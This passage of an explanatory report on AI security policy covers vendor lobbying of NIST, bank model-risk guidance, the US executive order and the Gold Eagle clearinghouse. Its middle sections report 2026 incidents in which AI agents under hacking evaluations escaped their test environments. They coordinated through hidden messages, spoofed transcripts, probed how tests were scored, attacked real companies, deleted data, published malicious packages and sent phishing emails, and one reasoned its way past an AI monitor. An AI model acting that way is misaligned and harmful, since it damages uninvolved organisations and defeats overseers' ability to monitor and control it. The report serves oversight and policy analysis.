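None of this shows that a particular firm persuaded NIST. The agency reported "a significant number of comments" on agents but did not say who sent them, and it was already working on agent identity. When many firms, several associations and the agency's own staff all favour an idea, readers cannot tell from the final text whose comment mattered.

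CrowdStrike had asked NIST to recommend AIDR throughout the profile. NIST's list of possible additions does not use the term, but it includes detecting suspicious prompts, unexpected use of tools and misuse of permissions, all of which an AIDR product might do. A company could follow NIST's version with a CrowdStrike rival's product or with software it wrote itself, whereas a recommendation to use AIDR would send it to the few vendors that sell something under that name.

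In October 2025, CrowdStrike asked the White House for a review of 2011 guidance that told American banks how to check the mathematical models they use, for instance in lending. It complained that some banks were applying the guidance to every product containing AI, including security software, and expected suppliers to describe all their algorithms. Less than six months later, three bank regulators withdrew the guidance and issued a replacement.

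The replacement gives CrowdStrike only part of what it wanted. It leaves out generative AI and agents and concentrates on models that support a bank's important business, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). But it still covers other kinds of AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. Security software has long used these older kinds, and CrowdStrike says its own has for a decade. A bank could therefore still ask for the descriptions that CrowdStrike finds burdensome.

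No one can show that CrowdStrike caused the change, either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, cited its experience of supervising banks, advances in technology and "industry feedback", without naming a company. The OCC had already begun to clarify the old guidance, and CrowdStrike had written to a different part of the government. Banks had at least as much reason as CrowdStrike to complain, because they did most of the work.

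### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

The bank guidance also shows how a document can gain more force than it was meant to have. The 2011 text was about models that make financial decisions. If CrowdStrike's account is right, cautious banks also applied it to security software and passed the work on to their suppliers. Suppliers that wanted a bank's business had little choice but to answer its questions, although the regulator had never addressed them. The bank regulators tried to prevent this in 2026 by stating that they would not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance.

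Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's guidance on agents to become binding in a similar way, through lawsuits, government contracts and insurance. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. Suppose a clinic's AI agent sends patients' records to a stranger after NIST advised companies to limit what agents can send. The patients' lawyers would cite that advice as evidence of what a careful clinic would have done. The clinic could argue that it had good reasons to act differently, but it would have to explain them to a judge or jury.

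Governments can require their suppliers to meet a standard by writing it into contracts. A supplier that also sells to private customers will often meet the standard for them too, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive. Insurers can ask applicants whether they follow the standard, and charge more or refuse cover if they don't. If a company answers falsely, its insurer may refuse to pay a claim.

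For AI agents, this is still largely a prediction, because NIST has published no general guide to securing them that a court or an insurer could use. The argument is still convincing, because each of these institutions needs a benchmark and few have the expertise to write their own. It also means security firms give up less than they appear to when they ask for voluntary guidance, since a product category that NIST recommended could be written into contracts and insurance forms without a legislature voting for it.

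### The charge of self-interest

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee or advise. Wallsten and Oh Lam take this concern seriously but doubt that it currently applies to the rules on AI agents. The companies that commented sell models, identity services, cloud computing, monitoring and isolation software. Each would like NIST to stress its own part of the system and has little reason to let a company that sells another part write the rules alone. No part is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to define the whole.

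This competition protects buyers from a single dominant firm, but not from requests that most vendors share. If NIST recommended identity services, monitoring and isolation together, every vendor could benefit, and customers would pay for all three. Some large customers did comment, including JPMorgan Chase and the American Bankers Association. Clinics and small wholesalers are unlikely to write to NIST, although a long list of controls would burden them far more than it would a bank.

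ACT, an association of app developers, was the only commenter to raise the effect on competition directly. It warned NIST not to assume that every company has the capacity of the largest cloud providers. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, recommended running agents on separate virtual machines instead of in containers, where programs share the core of one operating system. Virtual machines isolate agents better but generally need more computing power. If such controls cost a small developer $100,000 a year, they would take 10% of an annual revenue of $1 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could spend a hundred times as much on them, and that would be only 0.1% of its revenue.

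Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more about the choice of a technical design. Several companies want NIST to build on their own approach to agent identity. GoDaddy, for example, sells internet domain names and proposed a naming service for agents that relies on them. If NIST chose that design, companies that run agents would have a reason to register domain names, and rivals would have to make their products work with a system that GoDaddy already understood. GoDaddy would gain this advantage even if it had no improper influence over NIST and its design were the best one available. The same could happen with a certification scheme or a required layer of rules outside the model.

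NIST can reduce the risk by describing the result it wants and letting companies choose the method. Its May essay does this by calling for unique agent identities without choosing a system to provide them. But agents from different companies can recognise each other only if they use compatible systems, so someone still has to choose one. A public specification that any company can implement would limit the advantage of the company that designed it, but that company would still have a head start.

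Wallsten and Oh Lam argue from the structure of the market. They do not measure how often NIST accepted firms' requests, and they conclude only that the effects on competition deserve attention. A proper test would compare many requests, including some from people with nothing to sell, with NIST's final texts. That test will have to wait until NIST finishes its texts on agents and the Cyber AI Profile.

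### What the firms can see

Security firms tell governments that they have information governments need. They investigate break-ins at thousands of companies, so they can notice a new method of attack before any one victim could. CrowdStrike told NIST in March 2026 that break-ins aimed at cloud systems had risen by 37%, and that attackers had used valid accounts in 35% of cloud incidents. It said intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another, known as the "breakout time", and that the fastest took 27 seconds. If these figures are typical, a company that waits for an employee to read an alert will often respond too late.

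The figures support some of CrowdStrike's requests better than others. Attackers often misuse valid accounts, which is a good reason to monitor what agents do with their credentials, because a thief can use an agent's account as easily as a person's. Short breakout times are a good reason to automate part of the response. But none of the figures measures attacks on AI agents, and none shows that companies with AIDR suffer fewer break-ins. CrowdStrike also reported that "AI-enabled actors increased by 89%" in a year, but did not make clear whether it had counted attackers or attacks. That figure concerns people who use AI to attack others, and NIST had said it did not want comments on using agents for such attacks.

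Security firms also learn from testing. The Cybersecurity Coalition told NIST that when its industry attacks companies' AI systems in tests, serious flaws often appear within minutes. This is directly relevant to NIST's question about how to assess agents, and an agency that has never run such a test could not have known it. The coalition's public summary omits how many systems the testers attacked and how they chose them, so NIST could not work out how common the problem is.

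Other organisations besides security firms have a wide view of threats. Large cloud providers watch attacks on their own customers, AI developers can see how people misuse their models, and intelligence agencies follow foreign hackers whom no company could identify. In 2024 the security firm SentinelOne told NIST that China's use of AI in hacking might be visible only in the speed and efficiency of its operations, and that recognising this could take more knowledge of those operations than any single company has.

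NIST's procedure also makes it hard for firms to share their best evidence. The agency asked for concrete examples and case studies, but it publishes comments unredacted, so it told commenters to leave out confidential information. The details of a break-in usually belong to a customer who does not want them made public. Firms can send NIST totals and recommendations, but the agency cannot check these against the underlying cases.

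## What happened when AI developers hired a security firm to test their models?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems while Irregular, a small security firm, was testing them. Irregular meant the models to attack fictional companies on a closed network, but its test machines had an open connection to the internet. The problem came to light only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had separately broken into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran itself.

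### Why developers pay outsiders to measure hacking ability

A developer needs to know how well a new model can hack before releasing it, because models that hack well need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began such tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added more since. The company also uses outside firms for their more varied scenarios and independent assessment. Independence matters because a developer whose model scores high may have to delay the release or pay for more safeguards.

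Irregular was well established in testing AI models. According to a company press release, OpenAI cites Irregular's tests in its system cards (the documents that describe a new model and its risks), and Anthropic and the British government use Irregular's SOLVE framework to judge cyber risk.

The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester builds a small network of virtual computers, hides secret text (the "flag") on one of them, and gives the model a story and a goal. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the model had to help a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company gain access to sensitive data. The model then works by itself, sometimes for more than a day, and succeeds if it finds the flag. The tester doesn't tell the model what method to use, because the aim is to see what it comes up with.

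Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a typical job involves thousands of simulations. The firm runs them on the new model and at least one other for comparison, and usually delivers results within 48 to 72 hours.

Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests. The models they sell come with filters that block requests for help with hacking, and a test with the filters on would measure the filters instead of the model. The test environment therefore has to provide the protection that the missing safeguards normally would. Testers disagree about how isolated this environment should be. Irregular argues that a model tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is, because real attackers use the internet.

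Sometimes a developer runs its own tests and asks outsiders only to review them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make it with further training. It then had outside assessors review the methods and results rather than repeat the tests, which would have taken too many resources. Such a review can find flaws in the reasoning, but the reviewers don't measure the risk themselves.

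### OpenAI's own test and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI, not a security firm, ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, an internal evaluation called ExploitGym in which models try to exploit software flaws. Some of its tasks may have no known solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

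OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline. During training in May, they began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages, and later that month they reached the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the notes or understand what they meant, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents were online again and had a new message board, and on 10 July they turned to Hugging Face.

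Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company connected the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July. By then the agents had run programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The episode led to the state investigations of OpenAI.

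METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so an investigator could not simply trust the record.

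METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI similarly explained that most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but had read online that ExploitGym also checks how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents' attack on another company did not raise their scores.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after learning what to look for. Leaving the riskiest tests out of this monitoring is still hard to defend.

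### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its model, could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, all in Irregular's environment. It told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July.

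Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done the same kind of thing (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed a case on 5 August, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google was the last to confirm a case, on 18 September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

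The incidents happened because the developers told the models they had no internet access, when Irregular's machines were in fact connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. In one scenario, Irregular had also invented a company name that happened to match a real web address. Models that failed to reach the fictional company found the real one and attacked it.

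Models from several developers attacked that address, so the developers' counts of victims may overlap. Anthropic's models did the most damage that is publicly known. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

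Britain's AI Security Institute had a separate incident in late July that is easy to confuse with these. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools and told them which networks to attack, but had not told them how they could use the rest of the internet. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved an OpenAI model and did no known harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did worse, including sending phishing emails to real software developers, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

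| Who ran the test | Whose models | When the models acted | When someone noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | May to July; Hugging Face from 10 July | First signs in late May; alarm on 19 July | Dozens of Hugging Face servers entered; some private data taken |
| Irregular | Anthropic | January, and again from April | 23 and 24 July; the January case in August | Data copied and deleted at one company; malicious package run on 15 systems; other break-ins |
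| Irregular | OpenAI | No date given | By 29 July | One website exploited and its data reached |
| Irregular | Meta | Early July | By late July | Information read and a website's database changed |
| Irregular | Google | May | By late July | Systems at three companies entered |
| AI Security Institute | Anthropic and OpenAI | From 25 July | 28 July | Malicious code planted in a real software project; phishing emails |

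### Why it took months to notice

The earliest known case at Irregular dates from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts that staff later found while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. By the end of July, it had reached two victims, neither of whom had noticed the intrusion.

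Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary monitoring tools also help little, because they flag hacking, which the models are supposed to do. Anthropic's July review also found that bad runs were rare, with six among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening any of the six.

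The open connection should still have been caught, even if such incidents were rare. The machines could reach the internet whether or not a model tried to, so a network check before the first run would have found the fault. Faster detection was also possible. At the AI Security Institute, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

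Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and that it fixed the problem the same day. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that he also mentioned time pressure. The developers that wanted results in two or three days share some of the blame for leaving little time to check the environment. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more thoroughly.

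### What Irregular disclosed

On 7 August, after three developers had named Irregular, Martin asked whether any other clients were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the firm could not "go into further details". The spokesperson called the three known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faults in the setup or unannounced break-ins.

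Six weeks later, Irregular confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it appears to have known about Google's case when it declined to answer. In its own account, which EconoTimes dates to August, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until September.

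Irregular stayed silent because its clients were still deciding what to announce, and a testing firm that reveals its clients' secrets would soon lose them. It also says it made sure the affected parties were notified. But its silence left each developer to choose when the public would learn of a fault at a shared supplier, and other companies that were using or considering Irregular could not tell how far the problem went.

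Irregular also wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic's report contradicts this, since each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one involved the unlucky company name. A single error in how Irregular set up its machines could still explain all three.

### Was the tester at fault, or the models?

Constantin argues that the incident is about how developers manage suppliers rather than what AI can do, because it involved one badly configured test environment, not four developers losing control of four models. Irregular similarly says that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the attacked site lacked common protections and most frontier models could have broken in.

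Anthropic agreed at first, saying in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that should make a model behave as its developer intends. Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic assumed Claude believed this. By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

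Experiments had changed Anthropic's view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and altered the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the scenario was a simulation and the newer models always identified it as one before acting.

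Both explanations hold. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline, so Irregular's error was a necessary cause. But a model that dismisses signs that a target is real could do so elsewhere, and a tester that only counts captured flags would miss this behavior. Anthropic's own pre-release checks also missed it because the company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

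### New rules for testers

Anthropic wrote the first detailed rules itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- keep the environment offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation
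- have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real tests begin
- confirm that each task has a solution, because models that get stuck look for targets elsewhere
- state which systems and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of facts ("You do not have internet access")
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

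By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed outside tests on these terms. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with its testers on scope, isolation and stopping conditions. Irregular promised a white paper on best practice, but by early November it had not announced a publication date.

In October, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The agencies recommend stronger technical controls on these environments and outside monitoring tools that check whether a model is using access it should not have. They also advise testers to search their systems for hidden messages between agents, which the agents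 at OpenAI had used to coordinate.

The agencies warn developers not to rely solely on AI to watch AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost that, because there is too much data for people to read. Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and at one minute each a person would need about 77 working years to read them. Yet Anthropic found that one of its newer AI monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. AI can do most of the reading, but fixed rules outside the model should limit what a model can access.

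The guidance also calls for shutdown policies, which set out when to take a model or a test offline. Under the guidance, senior executives would decide whether to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. OpenAI's experience supports this advice, since the company restarted its tests in July without connecting the outage to what one of its teams had seen in May. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

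Finally, the agencies encourage developers to let independent outside auditors assess their controls and monitoring. This differs from Irregular's job, which was to measure what models could do. Nobody outside the two companies was checking whether Irregular's environment was safe. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised a related question in a letter to Meta, asking how the company had authorised the use of a model with reduced safeguards.

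### Nonprofits or established security firms?

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, both to test their models and to investigate when something goes wrong. Johnson reports that these critics ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity or incident-response firms, which investigate break-ins professionally.

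There is a good case for hiring established firms. Closing off a network, keeping reliable logs and noticing unusual traffic are old skills, and Irregular's failures were of this kind. A large firm can also send a team at any hour and does not depend on a handful of AI developers for its income. Irregular had only 50 employees in September, according to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026).

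But Irregular is a security firm with $80 million from investors who know the industry, and it still left the connection open. OpenAI's staff and a government institute also failed to keep models within bounds that summer. The incidents therefore give little reason to think one type of organisation is safer than another.

The specialists are better than incident-response firms at explaining what a model did. An incident-response firm can trace an intruder's route and close it, but it is used to human intruders, who do not leave thousands of pages of reasoning behind. It is less likely to know how to restart a model mid-task with altered evidence, or how to judge whether the model's written reasoning matches what goes on inside it. Without such work, Anthropic would have kept its first, mistaken explanation.

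OpenAI in fact used both. CrowdStrike helped check its account of the intrusion, while METR and Redwood investigated why the models had misbehaved. This division of labour answers part of the criticism and would also suit testing. An established firm could inspect the environment before a test, and specialists could design the tasks and interpret the results.

The critics have a stronger point about how few outside investigators there are. METR investigated OpenAI's incident, agreed to investigate Anthropic's, and has close access to both companies. If its methods miss something, few others are in a position to notice.

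### What the assessors are allowed to see and publish

An assessor's independence depends partly on its contract. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, it worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". However, if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would never have known about it.

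The terms improved in the autumn. Anthropic's agreement on the Irregular incidents, signed by September and set to run for eight weeks at first, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

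OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These agreements address a real weakness, because an outsider who sees only what a company chooses to write down cannot find what it left out. But the comparison with bank examiners goes too far, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, set the scope and can let the agreements lapse.

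### Who pays the tester

Developers also choose and pay firms like Irregular. One of Irregular's founders told Globes that the firm had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He also said the firm helps train its clients' models to be safer, so it improves some of the products it is hired to judge. In August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described the startup as under scrutiny, but by late September it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

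Clients may have stayed with Irregular because they accepted part of the blame, or because few other firms can do the work. Either way, the failure did little harm to its business. There is no evidence that Irregular softened a result to please a client, but a tester that wants to be hired again has a reason to do so, and an outsider would find it hard to detect.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which changed several things at once:

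- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of the readings the auditors reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

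Some of this applies to AI. Developers' safety policies set thresholds, such as a level of hacking ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and a paid tester could be similarly tempted to report a result just below the threshold. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 but lets developers choose and pay the auditor, much as Gujarat did before the experiment. A levy on large developers could fund a central pool instead.

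Other parts of the Gujarat experiment carry over less well to AI. Two engineers who measure a plant's smoke with the same instrument should get about the same reading, but two honest testers can give a model different hacking scores because the result depends on the tasks, the tools and how hard they try. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job, whereas a random draw among three or four AI specialists would often pick one that had recently worked for the same developer. Developers would also have to open their most valuable systems to people they had not chosen. Because the plants received the reforms as a package, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

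Irregular left the connection open through carelessness and haste, so paying the firm from a pool would not have prevented the problem. Repeat checks might have. An engineer who tried to open a website on one of the test machines would have found the open connection in a few minutes.

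## Which parts of government handle AI security, and how do they use private firms?

No single US agency is in charge of AI security. Under an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA judges how dangerous a model is, the Treasury runs a centre for handling software flaws, and CISA protects civilian government networks. Most of the order depends on voluntary cooperation from companies. Britain keeps more of the expertise in public bodies, chiefly the AI Security Institute, which tests models itself and publishes some of its results.

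### What the order contains

The central term in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is "covered frontier model", a model whose hacking ability is above a threshold. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring that ability and setting the threshold. The NSA director decides which models are above it, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

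The EU and the American states define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Testing hacking ability is more direct, because a smaller model can hack better than a larger one. The agencies have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since attackers could learn from them and a model that had seen the answers in training would get a misleading score. But outsiders cannot check the NSA's decisions, and developers receive the results only where the agencies think it appropriate. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that this secrecy undermines public trust, in the United States and abroad.

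Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days come before the release to partners, although press reports often describe them as coming before the public release. For example, if a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September, and the partners would have it two months before the public. The order does not limit how long partners can have a model before the public does.

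A clause in the same section states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit, so an agency cannot use the order as its legal basis for one. The clause does not remove powers that agencies have under other laws, and it cannot stop Congress from creating a licence. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order forbids agencies to impose licences on AI products, but the clause's wording is narrower than that.

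In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security concerns, then relaxed the demand weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer that knows the government can do this has a strong reason to volunteer its next model for review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

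### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he disliked parts of it and did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Defense One attributes the delay to industry complaints about overregulation but does not name the companies. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models and was still reluctant to regulate AI.

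Others thought the final order too weak. Senator Josh Hawley told reporters he wanted mandatory reviews, which a bill he had introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal would require. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also asked Congress for mandatory rules, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

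Thirty days gives the government ample time to measure a model's hacking ability, since Irregular usually delivered test results in two or three days. It may be too short to repair the flaws the model finds. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix one flaw before they publish it, and a strong model may find thousands.

### What the agencies have done since

| Task | Who is in charge | Position in autumn 2026 |
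|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are covered | NSA | Tests and threshold are classified |
| Arranging early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Framework final in August, unpublished in mid-October |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developers and the government together | No criteria in the order |
| Handling reports of software flaws | Treasury, with help from CISA and the Pentagon | Open since mid-July |
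| Protecting civilian federal networks | CISA | Agency has lost a third of its staff |
| Coordinating the federal effort | Super Intelligence Force | Announced on 4 October without stated powers |

The agencies finished the voluntary framework roughly on time. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August, two days after the deadline, and said that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official gave no details of its contents. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential. The framework's text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when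 Conner wrote that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

OpenAI, Google and others did not wait for the framework. They had submitted their latest models for review by 24 June, and the White House was urging Meta to do the same, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. No public list shows which models the NSA has since classed as covered, so it is impossible to say whether the reviews have changed a model or delayed a release.

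In late September, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), described the accord as effectively letting the industry police itself.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

AI models find flaws in software faster than people can fix them. Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and change, say that AI-generated reports of flaws have overwhelmed them. Some reports are accurate, others are nonsense, and many describe the same flaw. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to sort the reports. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days late, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports.

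Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to the institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, which can work with the affected program's maker before the flaw becomes public. Engineers from industry and government are meant to check the flaws, remove duplicates and help fix the most dangerous ones first. Gold Eagle also tries to keep several teams from searching the same program while other programs go unsearched, but it cannot order a company to fix anything.

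The government has not disclosed which companies belong to Gold Eagle, the White House initiative to coordinate work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source models were taking part but did not name any, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Anthropic has said it will join. At the launch, the administration had not specified who would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

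There is no good evidence yet that Gold Eagle works. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found its value unclear a month after the launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also advised the Treasury to record a baseline, because without one nobody would know whether the programme had helped. Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to intervene.

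Some critics of Gold Eagle have an interest in similar programmes. Dan Lorenc, who doubted that most people would report flaws to Gold Eagle first, heads Chainguard, which runs a programme called Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. The Linux Foundation has another, and so do IBM and Red Hat. But Lorenc also saw a role for Gold Eagle in telling people about flaws and what to do about them, which private programmes would struggle to do. For example, if an intelligence agency knew that foreign hackers were targeting water companies, the clearinghouse could prioritise those companies' repairs.

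A collection of unrepaired flaws is also a tempting target. Moussouris compared breaking into it to hitting a jackpot, since one theft could replace attacks on more than a thousand separate projects. In *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny* (Tarre, 2026), Shayne Higdon, head of the security firm Wallarm, made the same point and wondered what would happen to the flaws before they were fixed. The order makes the NSA one of the clearinghouse's advisers. Because the NSA also spies on foreign computers and can use unrepaired flaws to do it, researchers may want a written promise that it will not hold back reports.

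Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing the weaknesses they find. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting a weakness in its own systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection when they share this information, but Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that Congress had extended it only to the end of September. A senior official told The Record that without a renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearinghouse's success will depend on whether companies contribute what they find.

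### A task force without CISA

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other named members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not say what powers the group would have or who would oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

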